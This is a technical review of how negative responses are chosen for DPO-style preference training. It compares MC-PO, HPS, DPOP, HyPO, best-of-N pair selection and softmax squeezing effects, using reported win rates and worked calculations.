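| Negative | Probability before | Probability now | Ratio | Share of current samples | Kernel, β = 1 | Kernel, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 73% | 52% | 33.5% |
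| C | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 24% | 27% | 33.3% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 4% | 21% | 33.2% |

The kernel columns assume a list that contains each negative once. B gets the largest share of the draws because training has not yet reduced its probability, and D gets a fifth of them at $\beta=1$ although the model hardly ever produces it. If the reference model had sampled the list, B would also appear in it more often than D. Combined with the kernel weights at $\beta=1$, these frequencies would reproduce the shares in the fifth column.

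Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$, which gives one candidate twice the weight of another only if their log-ratios differ by 69, or about 0.23 per token for 300-token responses. DPO with a small $\beta$ can move a model that far, so the kernel can still affect sampling, but early in training the draw must be close to uniform.

A small $\beta$ also weakens the likelihood argument. With the reference model as the proposal, the log-probabilities of $p_\theta$ move only $\beta$ times as far from the reference as the language model's do. At $\beta=0.01$, fitting $p_\theta$ to the ideal model would therefore push the language model 100 times too far. The 2026 version adds a proof that the estimated gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is unbiased if $\mu=p_\theta$. But $p_\theta$ is $\mu$ reweighted by $e^{\hat r}$, so the two are equal only if every response has the same implicit reward, as is the case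 before training. The theory motivates the kernel, but experiments are needed to justify using it.

### Experiments with MC-PO

Chen and colleagues trained models in two settings. In the first, they used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from several language models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They used the top response as the chosen one, discarded the second, and drew the negative from the other five. They trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that had so far been trained only to imitate good answers.

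In the second setting, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, generated six responses to each prompt from the UltraFeedback dataset, two each at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 picked the best response by comparing them in pairs, and the other five served as possible negatives. This is the only setting in which the reference model generated the candidates.

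Plain DPO drew its negative at random from the same candidates. Another model, Mistral Large, then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on two sets of open-ended questions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Model in training | Test | DPO, random negative | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 25.07 ± 6.81 | 30.86 ± 0.91 |
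| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 42.01 ± 11.88 | 52.75 ± 2.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 35.84 ± 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arena-Hard | 60.25 ± 2.12 | 63.77 ± 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 64.22 ± 1.01 | 66.90 ± 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.88 ± 0.79 | 76.71 ± 0.24 |

MC-PO scored higher than DPO in all six comparisons. Its largest gains were on Mistral-7B, but these are the least certain because they are smaller than one standard deviation of DPO's results across runs. MC-PO's results on that model varied far less between runs, which may matter as much in practice as its higher average.

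Chen and colleagues describe the gains as smaller when all candidates come from one model, and suggest that those candidates are too similar. Their description fits the Arena-Hard results, where MC-PO gained less than one point over DPO and scored below another method, CPO. But on AlpacaEval, MC-PO gained 2.7 points over DPO, slightly more than the 2.1 points it gained with Llama-3.1-8B on Nectar.

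In the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues also generated new responses with the current model at three points during training. With these responses, MC-PO's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 66.90% to 72.63%. DPO with random negatives, also trained on new responses, matched that 72.63%. On Arena-Hard, it reached 73.28%, compared with 77.71% for MC-PO. Unless the matching figures are a copying error, the whole AlpacaEval gain came from the new responses rather than the kernel.

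To test the selection rule more directly, Chen and colleagues replaced the random draw with two fixed choices: Max, which always takes the candidate with the highest weight, and Min, which always takes the one with the lowest. On Llama-3.1-8B with Nectar, weighted random sampling worked best overall, and Max did about as well when all five negatives were available. Min did worst, and its results varied most between runs. These results are the study's clearest evidence that implicit reward is useful for choosing negatives.

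A likely explanation is that Max picks responses whose faults training has not yet addressed. Each prompt comes up only twice in two epochs, so the implicit rewards of its candidates mostly reflect what the model has learned from other prompts. If the model has learned to avoid curt answers, for example, a curt answer will have a low implicit reward, and Min will keep choosing answers of that kind. DPO then gives those pairs a small weight, because the model already ranks the two responses correctly.

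Chen and colleagues also removed the best of the five negatives one at a time, and both MC-PO and Max got worse as they did so. Among these responses, a wider score gap did not make up for losing good negatives. But each removal also left the kernel with fewer responses to choose from, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

MC-PO also gained from using several negatives at once in the loss over $M+1$ responses. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on Nectar.

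| Test | Selection | One negative | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Random | 33.74 | 33.73 | 34.36 |
| AlpacaEval | Kernel | 35.84 | 36.73 | 37.40 |
| Arena-Hard | Random | 60.25 | 61.53 | 61.16 |
| Arena-Hard | Kernel | 63.77 | 64.53 | 66.16 |

One negative from the kernel did better than three random ones. Making a separate DPO pair from every rejected candidate quadrupled the training time and reached only 34.18% on AlpacaEval and 59.62% on Arena-Hard, so the kernel's gain did not come simply from training on more negatives. Training with the kernel still takes longer than DPO because the current model must compute the probability of every candidate. Chen and colleagues put the added time at about 30%.

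### Swapping two tokens

A negative whose text nearly matches the chosen response can do great damage. Chen and colleagues copied the chosen response for each prompt, swapped two of its tokens at random, and added the copy to the candidates.

| Negative | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Always the near-copy | 1.08% | 3.17% |
| Random candidate (DPO) | 23.62% | 50.51% |
| Kernel (MC-PO) | 28.98% | 58.09% |

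Always using the near-copy as the negative ruined the model. Pushing down a text that shares almost all its tokens with the chosen response can also lower the chosen response's probability, as a later section explains. The near-copy is a hard negative only because its text is similar to the chosen response, since a model would rarely swap two tokens at random. The captioning experiment described earlier also used small edits as negatives and improved its model, but GPT-4o wrote those edits to be plausible, and the researchers filtered out very unlikely ones.

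Chen and colleagues call MC-PO robust to these copies, but the copies still lowered its win rate by 6.9 points on AlpacaEval and 5.7 on Arena-Hard. DPO with random negatives lost about 10 points on each. The researchers say MC-PO lost less because its kernel uses log-probabilities and so prefers negatives that are hard in meaning. This does not follow from the formula, because scrambled text is unlikely under both the current model and the reference model, and the ratio cancels that out. At first the kernel should pick the copy as often as any other candidate. It could start to avoid the copies only after training had lowered the probability of scrambled text in general. Counting how often the kernel picked the copy at each stage would test this explanation.

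### False negatives

A false negative is a good response that the training data treats as a bad one. Contrastive learning is prone to false negatives because some of the noise samples closest to the data could just as well have been data. In preference learning, a prompt may have several good answers, and labeling one as chosen makes the rest negatives.

Favouring negatives that the model rates highly makes it more likely that a negative is as good as the chosen response, and more so as the model improves. Suppose nine of ten candidates are poor and one is as good as the chosen response. A uniform random draw picks the good one 10% of the time. If the model has learned to recognize good answers and gives the good candidate an implicit reward 3 higher than the others, the kernel picks it 69% of the time.

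The DPO weight strengthens this effect. If the good candidate has the same implicit reward as the chosen response, its pair gets a weight of 0.5, while a poor candidate's pair gets 0.05. Even over many random draws, the good candidate would account for 54% of the total weight. With the kernel, it would account for 96%, so nearly all of the training on this prompt would go into separating two equally good answers.

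Chen and colleagues reduced this risk when they discarded the second-ranked response to make the pairs less noisy. This was sensible, because the second of seven responses may well be as good as the first. But a fixed rank is a crude filter, since all seven responses to an easy question may be good, while the second response to a hard one may already be wrong.

### Hard Preference Sampling

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, also favour hard negatives, but they mean negatives that score nearly as well as the chosen response. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, starts from the same loss over several responses as MC-PO. It then draws one negative with probability

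$$q(y_i)=\frac{e^{\gamma\,r(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\,r(y_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the score from a separate reward model and the sum runs over the negatives. The current model's probabilities play no part in the selection.

The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. Zou and colleagues define it as greater than 1, but in their experiments they raised it from −5 to 5 in stages during training. We can apply the rule to B, C and D after dividing their scores by 10 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

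| Stage of training | γ | B (0.7) | C (0.3) | D (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −5 | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Middle | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| End | 5 | 86% | 12% | 3% |

Training thus begins with wide score gaps and ends with narrow ones. It is reasonable to learn the obvious differences first, but with this order the results don't show whether narrow gaps are better throughout training.

Zou and colleagues prove that as $\gamma$ approaches infinity, the method maximizes the difference in implicit reward between the chosen response and the second-best one. This is the right aim if only one response per prompt is acceptable, which is how they define the task, with safety in mind. If the second-best response is also a good answer, the method concentrates on lowering its reward. A large $\gamma$ most often selects this response, which Chen and colleagues discard. Zou and colleagues also offer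 an extension for prompts with several valid answers.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two helpfulness and safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 100 generated responses per prompt. For the DPO comparison, they paired the best response with the worst. On HH-RLHF, their method raised the difference in log-ratio between chosen and rejected responses from 0.35 to 2.72, but the loss trains that difference directly. A separate reward model scored the method's answers at 0.430 and DPO's at 0.431, so by that measure the answers did not improve.

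The new method did score higher with other judges. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, its answers beat DPO's in 59% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, lost in 14% and tied in the rest. Twenty people also rated answers to 30 prompts on a five-point scale, giving the new method an average of 3.93 and DPO 3.82. Together, these results suggest a modest gain over pairing the best answer with the worst.

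### Penalizing the reference model's greedy response

A method can also choose a negative by probability alone. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) keeps the ordinary DPO pair and adds a third response, the reference model's greedy response, which is generated by taking the most likely token at every step. The method is called DPOP, but it is unrelated to DPO-Positive, which has the same abbreviation.

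DPOP penalizes the greedy response $y_g$ only while the model in training still gives the pair's negative a higher probability than the chosen response. The total loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\;\log\pi_\theta(y_l)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\mathcal L_{\text{pen}}(y_g)$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{pen}}$ grows with the average log-probability per token of the greedy response. The factor in the middle acts only as a weight, and no gradient flows through it.

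After correction for the judge's preference for long answers, DPOP raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 66.9% to 78.2%. It also beat SimPO, which uses no reference model and reached 44.0% and 73.1%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Sun selected the penalty settings by their AlpacaEval results. With the fifth-best setting, Llama reached 43.5%, above DPO but below SimPO. One alternative form of the penalty scored slightly below plain DPO.

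No scorer checks whether the greedy response is bad. Among the four example responses, the greedy one would be B, which scores only one point below A, the best. The condition on the pair shows only that the model ranks the other two responses in the wrong order. It also compares the probabilities of whole responses, so the penalty can apply just because the chosen response is longer. Sun does not say when greedy responses are harmful habits and when they are acceptable answers that training should preserve.

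### Pairs whose negative the reference model prefers

The condition in DPOP compares probabilities under the model in training. DPO has a further problem when the reference model gives the negative a higher probability than the chosen response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call such a pair pessimistic. On UltraFeedback, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic even when the reference model had already been trained on preferences, and weaker reference models had more of them. They did not adjust for length, so some of these negatives may have a higher probability only because they are shorter.

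DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so its weight on a pessimistic pair can shrink before the model assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the negative. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the negative under the model in training, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. The DPO weight is $\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$. In an example from the paper with $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$, the weight has fallen to 0.12, although the model still assigns the negative 2.7 times the probability of the chosen response.

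HyPO replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ by zero whenever it is negative. The weight in the example becomes $\sigma(1)=0.73$, six times as large. If the reference model already prefers the chosen response, the pair keeps its DPO weight. HyPO therefore gives more weight than DPO to pairs in which the negative is more likely than the chosen response under the reference model, although it does not select the negatives.

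The size of the correction depends on $\beta$. Yuan and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ in their direct comparison with DPO. At that setting, the weights in the example would be 0.495 and 0.502, and the correction matters only if the log-probabilities differ by tens or hundreds, which is possible for long responses. With $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-100$ and $\Delta_\theta=-50$, for example, the weights would be 0.38 and 0.62.

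That comparison used Llama-3-8B and changed only the treatment of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. The trained model gave the chosen response the higher probability in 60.4% of evaluation pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO and 26.1% for DPO with ordinary training on the chosen responses added. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over DPO, but that gain also comes from a better reference model and an extra required margin. Those two additions account for nearly half of the improvement in their ablation on Llama 3.

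The evidence therefore supports training harder on likely negatives, provided that the labels are right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify errors when a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favors the negative. When the reference model favors a negative, it may be overrating a bad response, or the negative may be a good one, and the probabilities alone don't show which. The scores could help, since a wide score gap makes a wrong label less likely. Of the four methods, only MC-PO attempts to exclude narrow gaps, by leaving out the second-ranked response.

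## Two hundred samples per prompt: why the worst response is not the best negative

The usual way to build preference pairs from a model's own responses is to take the highest-scoring response in the candidate pool as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the negative. Pools of five are enough to improve a model this way. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the pool size to 200 in *Finding the Sweet Spot* and found that the extra samples mostly did not help.

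They started from two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they had fine-tuned on dialogues and the developer's own chat version. Each of the four models answered the UltraFeedback prompts at a temperature of 0.8, the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers, and the model was then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. All win rates below are length-corrected and come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions.

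Increasing the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 changed the win rate from 16.58% to 16.82% for the fine-tuned Llama, from 16.03% to 15.86% for the fine-tuned Mistral, and from 45.23% to 43.11% for Llama's chat version. Only Mistral's chat version improved clearly, from 30.96% to 33.49%.

### Seven positions in the reward distribution

A larger pool makes the best response better and the worst response worse, so Xiao and colleagues varied the two separately. For each prompt, they computed the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the 200 scores and selected seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to the points one and two SDs on either side of it. The spacing of these points varies by prompt. In two examples plotted in the study, the SD of the ArmoRM scores was 0.004 and 0.010, so the gap between two SDs below the mean and two SDs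 above it was more than twice as wide for the second prompt.

Seven positions give 21 pairs, and the higher-scoring response in each pair is the chosen one. Training each of the four models on each of the 21 datasets produced 84 trained models. The table shows the results when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean.

| Negative | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, chat | Mistral, fine-tuned | Mistral, chat |
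|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 200 | 14.82 | 42.63 | 15.33 | 30.91 |
| 2 SD below the mean | 19.45 | 48.18 | 18.09 | 32.62 |
| 1 SD below | 18.85 | 47.73 | 17.48 | 30.54 |
| Mean | 18.55 | 47.81 | 16.66 | 26.75 |
| 1 SD above | 15.86 | 34.63 | 11.23 | 21.90 |
| *Usual practice, 5 samples* | 16.58 | 45.23 | 16.03 | 30.96 |
| *Before DPO* | 7.50 | 23.75 | 6.90 | 17.63 |

A negative two SDs below the mean did best for all four models, and again when the maximum was the chosen response. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached 48.18%, about 3 points above the usual practice with five samples and 5 points above pairing the best of 200 samples with the worst. The pair with a gap of only one SD, where wrong labels are also more likely, reached 34.63%. Repeating part of the experiment with 400 samples gave a similar pattern, with 50.71% for the negative two SDs below the mean and 39.35% for the minimum.

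The other pairings suggest that an overly wide gap is not why the minimum is a poor negative. When the chosen response sits at the mean, the minimum is roughly 2.75 SDs below it, a narrower gap than the four SDs of the winning pair. The minimum still did worse than the response two SDs below the mean, for all four models. Across all chosen responses that allow this comparison, the minimum did worse in 18 of 20 cases.

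The gap alone doesn't determine the result either. Three of the pairings have a gap of exactly two SDs, but Llama's chat version scored 38.79%, 43.71% and 47.81% with them as the chosen response moved up from the mean to two SDs above it. A later section discusses the importance of the chosen response.

### How sharp is the optimum?

To avoid drawing 200 samples just to find a negative, Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five random samples as the negative and the best of the whole pool as the chosen response. They describe the worst of five as an effective proxy for the response two standard deviations below the mean.

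If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five responses is not a close match for a response two SDs below the mean. It lies 1.16 SDs below the mean on average and more than two SDs below for only 11% of prompts. For 80% of prompts, it lies between 0.3 and 2.0 SDs below. The study's appendix approximates the distance of the extremes from the mean as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which gives 1.79 SDs for five samples. This formula is meant for large $n$ and overstates the distance in small pools.

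The shortcut still worked. As the pool grew from 5 to 200 samples, results improved for all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama's chat version between 100 and 200. The rule for picking the negative didn't change, so the gains came from improvements in the chosen responses. They show that the worst of five is a good enough negative, but they don't show that it is the best one.

The optimum therefore looks broad on its upper side, at least for Llama. When the negative moved from two SDs below the mean to the mean itself, Llama's chat version lost less than half a point, while Mistral's lost almost six. But Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral's chat version with $\beta=0.1$ and the other three models with 0.01, so the difference may come from the training settings and not the model.

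Results worsen quickly on the lower side. The next table lists the expected position of the worst response, again assuming normally distributed scores, alongside the results of best-against-worst selection for Llama's chat version.

| Samples per prompt | Expected position of the worst | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.16 SD | 45.23 |
| 20 | −1.87 SD | 46.88 |
| 60 | −2.32 SD | 42.98 |
| 200 | −2.75 SD | 43.11 |
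| 400 | −2.97 SD | 42.01 |

If the table's SD values are right, a negative at −1.87 SD is fine, one at −2 SD is best, and one at −2.32 SD lowers performance by several points. That drop seems strangely steep, and it is more likely that real scores have a longer lower tail than the normal curve. The lowest-scoring response would then often be a failure, such as an answer in the wrong language, with a score much further below the mean than the table shows. Choosing the lowest score selects such a failure whenever the pool contains one, while choosing the score closest to two SDs below the mean avoids it. Reading a few hundred of the lowest-scoring responses would show whether this explanation is right.

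Xiao and colleagues also tried negatives three and four SDs below the mean, with the maximum as the chosen response. They got 44.10% and 43.61%, close to the 43.11% for the minimum. If the scores were normally distributed, the response nearest to −3 SD would be the minimum in at least three quarters of pools. These runs would then nearly repeat one experiment, and the one-point spread would roughly measure noise. If the lower tail is longer, the runs are partly separate tests, and negatives that far below the mean all do about equally badly.

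The advantage over usual practice also depends on the baseline. In their comparison with published results, Xiao and colleagues report 49.1% for their method with 400 samples. That figure matches their run with the negative two SDs below the mean, but does not obviously match one with the worst of five. The SimPO paper reported 48.2% for DPO on the same chat model with five samples and the usual pairing, so the lead is about one point. SimPO itself reached 53.7%.

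### Are the extreme pairs too easy?

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They recorded the training loss for six datasets that all used the maximum as the chosen response. Pairs with the minimum as the rejected response reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best models. Pairs with the response two SDs above the mean barely reduced the loss, a sign that the model could not distinguish the two responses. When the best response was paired with the worst, enlarging the pool from 5 to 400 also lowered the loss while the win rate fell.

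A low training loss doesn't prove overfitting, because extreme pairs are easier to separate and should reach a low loss even without it. The loss on held-out pairs of the same kind would be a better test, since it should rise if the model is overfitting.

The study's mathematical argument also has a gap. The difference in score between the best and worst of $n$ samples grows roughly as $2\sqrt{2\ln n}$ SDs, from which the study concludes that the term $\log\sigma(\cdot)$ in the DPO loss saturates, leaving little to learn. But the loss uses the difference in implicit reward, which starts at zero for every pair. Even if we used the difference in score instead, the term would not saturate with ArmoRM. With an SD of 0.004 and 200 samples, the formula gives a difference of about 0.027, and $\sigma(0.027)$ is 0.507.

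A milder version of the argument is plausible. A pair with loss $L$ has a weight of $1-e^{-L}$ in the DPO update, so the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.26 at a loss of 0.3 and 0.10 at a loss of 0.1. If the model learns within a few steps to tell the worst responses from the rest, it stops learning from those pairs early and improves less. This fits the results, since even the models trained on best against worst finished far above their starting points. The worst responses would have to be easy to distinguish because of the kind of response they are, not because the score gap is wide, since the lowest-scoring response was also a poor negative when the chosen response scored at the mean. For example, an answer in the wrong language is easy to tell from any normal answer, good or mediocre.

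### Does the reward model err at the extremes?

Choosing the lowest of 200 scores also selects for errors, since a response can score lowest because it is bad or because the reward model underrated it. Random error alone wouldn't make the lowest-scoring response a worse negative, however. If half the variance in the scores were normally distributed error, a response scoring 2.75 SDs below the mean would have an expected true quality 1.4 SDs below it, and one scoring 2 SDs below would have an expected true quality 1 SD below. This kind of error shrinks the expected gaps in quality but doesn't change their order.

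Reward-model errors could explain why the worst response is not the best negative only if they were concentrated among the lowest scores, for instance if the reward model gave terrible scores to good answers with odd formatting. If the highest scores were equally unreliable, the top-scoring response should be a poor chosen response for the same reason, but the results show no clear pattern of harm from using it. With the negative fixed at two SDs below the mean, replacing the chosen response at two SDs above the mean with the maximum changed the four models' results by −0.4, −0.1, +1.5 and +1.6 points. In the run with 400 samples, the same replacement lowered the result for Llama's chat version by 1.6 points.

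Xiao and colleagues repeated their recommended procedure with a second reward model, Skywork, and again saw performance improve and then plateau. That supports using the worst of five responses as the negative, but comparing the lowest-scoring response with those at other reward positions under Skywork would provide more evidence about scoring errors.

### Is the worst response too rare?

A third possible explanation is that the model rarely writes anything as bad as the worst of the 200 samples. The pairwise identity from the first section suggests this when we apply it to groups of responses with similar scores, weighting each group by its frequency times its score gap from the chosen response. If scores are normally distributed and the chosen response is two SDs above the mean, this weight is 0.80 for negatives at the mean, 0.73 at one SD below, 0.22 at two SDs below and 0.04 at 2.75 SDs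 below. It peaks at 0.41 SDs below the mean.

So the product correctly predicts that the minimum is a poor choice, but it ranks the other positions wrongly. It predicts that a negative two SDs below the mean will be much less useful than one at the mean, but in the experiments it was at least as good for every model. This is further evidence that probability times gap doesn't carry over directly to a fixed set of DPO pairs.

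*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives a different answer for the negatives. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the ideal negatives follow the distribution

$$\pi_l(y)\propto\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the model that training should produce. Putting in the form of $\pi^*$ from the first section reduces the fraction to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)}$, up to a constant, so the ideal negatives are the reference model's own responses tilted towards low scores. For normal scores with a standard deviation of $s$, the tilt moves the average down by $s$ SDs. The ideal position would be two SDs below the mean if $s$ happened to be 2 on the Bradley-Terry scale. With ArmoRM's raw scores it would be almost at the mean, and with Skywork's, whose SD was 3.7 and 5.4 in the study's two examples, it would be beyond the worst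 of 200. The derivation also assumes ordinary samples as chosen responses, whereas Xiao and colleagues took theirs from the top.

The rarity discussed so far is that of a score, which is different from how unlikely a text is. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request once in 200 samples, always in the same ten words, and otherwise writes 300-token answers that never repeat. The refusal scores lowest, but its sampling probability of 0.005 is many orders of magnitude higher than that of any single answer. In other pools, the worst response may be a garbled text with a low probability at every token. The study selected responses by score alone and did not vary their likelihood, so it can't show whether the lowest-scoring response works poorly as a negative because the model was unlikely to write it.

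The data for such a test would be easy to produce. In a pool of 200, about 12 responses should score between 1.5 and 2.5 SDs below the mean. Training one model with the most likely of the 12 as the negative and another with the least likely would vary the likelihood while hardly changing the score gap.

### What best-of-N data teaches a reward model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, offer a theory of how pool size affects a reward model trained on the pairs. DPO trains its implicit reward with the same Bradley-Terry loss. In the simplest version of the theory, the chosen response is the best of $N$ samples, and the negative is a separate sample from the same source.

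Let $F(y)$ be the share of the source's responses that score no higher than $y$. All $N$ candidates score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, and from this Pukdee and colleagues work out how often each response is the best. With unlimited data, the learned reward of $y$ is the logarithm of how much more often it appears as the chosen response than as the negative. For a better response $y$ and a worse one $y'$, the difference in learned reward is

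$$N\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}+\text{a bounded term}$$

The gap between the learned rewards for two responses $y$ and $y'$ grows in proportion to $N$. The rate depends on what Pukdee and colleagues call the between mass, $F(y)-F(y')$, which is the probability that a new response scores between the two. The original scores affect the result only through their order. If hardly any responses score between 3 and 7, the learned rewards for those two scores move apart only slowly as $N$ grows.

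If scores are normally distributed and the better response is two standard deviations above the mean, each extra candidate increases the difference by 0.67 when the worse response is at the mean, 1.82 when it is one standard deviation below, and 3.76 when it is two below. Large differences are easy to learn because a small error in the reward model can't reverse them.

As $N$ grows, best-against-worst data covers a narrower range of comparisons. The pairs increasingly match a response from the top of the distribution with one from the bottom, and rarely match a good answer with a mediocre one. This could be another reason for the decline that Xiao and colleagues found.

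In the experiments, a larger $N$ lowered accuracy only on artificial data, where $N=2$ scored up to 10 points higher than $N=8$ with 131,072 pairs. With real responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger $N$ helped when there were few pairs, and a smaller $N$ matched it but never beat it when there were many. Pairing the best response with the worst also worked better than pairing it with a random one when there were few pairs, and about equally well when there were many. The same reward model supplied both the training and test labels, so scoring errors at the extremes could not hurt accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues leave open how such data would affect a language model trained on it.

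They did find that the source of the responses matters. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses to the source raised accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. They attribute this to mediocre responses filling the space between harmful and acceptable ones. Adding high-scoring responses also hurt performance on grade-school maths problems.

### Later tests of wide and narrow gaps

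Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, varied the minimum score gap in repeated rounds of DPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o added one of its own and rated them all from 0 to 6. They trained on every pair of responses whose scores differed by at least the minimum.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating of negatives | Win rate against GPT-4o |
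|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13 |

The untrained model scored 31.71%. A middle value did best, as in the study by Xiao and colleagues, but each row is a single run and the whole range is only 2.4 points. For comparison, two uncorrected win rates in the same paper have standard errors of about 1.7 points. More strikingly, the widest gap did as well as the narrowest with about 1/80 of the pairs. The sweep doesn't test the extreme negatives that hurt Llama's chat version, because the worst of six responses is seldom far into the tail. If scores are normally distributed, it is on average only 1.27 SDs below the mean.

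Selecting the worst response worked well for Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only learned to imitate good answers. Before this training, the model's average score on four tests was 0.506. Training on random pairs raised it by 0.046, and pairing the best response with the worst raised it by 0.111. A method that tended to pair two strong responses raised it by only 0.023.

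These results are more consistent with the earlier ones than they seem. The worst of 30 normal scores lies 2.04 SDs below the mean on average, almost exactly where Xiao and colleagues found their optimum (though the scores of 30 models of very different sizes may not be normal). The chosen responses in best-against-worst pairs are also better than those in random pairs. And the negatives came from other models, so the experiment provides little evidence about which of a model's own mistakes it should train on.

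Melikidze and colleagues did slightly better with a rule that favors a wide gap but doesn't always pick the extremes. It draws a random estimate of each response's quality, with more spread where a reward model is less certain, and pairs the responses with the highest and lowest estimates. This gained 0.127 on average and needed ratings for only two responses per prompt instead of 30. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it gained 0.050, while pairing the best response with the worst lost 0.016.

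Choosing pairs with wide score gaps is still common. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a minimum gap, then keeps the four pairs per prompt with the widest gaps, using no response more than twice. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), however, argues that the choice of negative often matters less than the quality of the chosen response.

Other rules combine the score gap with the gap in implicit reward, but they disagree about which implicit gaps are useful. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) favours pairs with a wide score gap and a small implicit one, because the scorer is confident about them and the model has not yet learned them. *Less is More* ranks a pair lower if either gap is small. The implicit gap may measure different things in the two papers. *Larger or Smaller* computes it from the model that is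 about to be trained, so a small gap means there is something left to learn. *Less is More* computes it from small models trained on a sample of the data, so a small gap may mean that the label doesn't fit the pattern of the other labels.

A fixed threshold for either kind of gap is unlikely to suit every dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs that the model already separates by more than a margin, which it sets at a percentile of the gaps in the data. The 95th percentile worked for a Llama dataset with small gaps, and the 99.9th worked for a Mistral dataset with large ones. Using the 99.9th percentile on the Llama dataset sharply lowered performance and led to repetitive text.

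## What happens when training pushes down an unlikely response

The experiments with 200 samples per prompt left open whether a negative can do harm simply because the model was unlikely to write it, but the mathematics of training gives a reason to expect that it can. When training lowers the probability of one response, the probability of others must rise. If the penalized response had almost no probability to lose, the probability they gain is taken mainly from responses outside the pair. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

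### The softmax gradient

At each step, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To keep the example small, we can treat four whole responses as if each were a single token. Pushing down response $y$ means moving the logits against the gradient of $\log p_y$. With a step of size $\eta$, the logits change by

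$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for every other response } i$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to the response's current probability, so the leader's logit rises most.

Suppose the four probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and $\eta=1$. Penalizing the least likely response lowers its logit by 0.98 and raises the others by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08. The first row of the table gives the resulting probabilities, and the other rows give the results for two negatives with higher initial probabilities.

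| Penalized response | Leader (0.60) | Second (0.30) | Third (0.08) | Fourth (0.02) | Share of the leader's gain taken from the penalized response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.687 | 0.254 | 0.054 | 0.005 | 18% |
| Second | 0.810 | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.015 | 90% |
| Leader | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.095 | 0.022 | – |

In the first row, the leader gains 0.087, but only 0.015 of that comes from the penalized response. The rest comes from the second and third responses, which may have been good. When the negative is likely, as in the second row, most of the leader's gain comes from the response we wanted to suppress. But the leader gains even more than in the first row, so choosing a likely negative doesn't prevent probability from concentrating on the leader.

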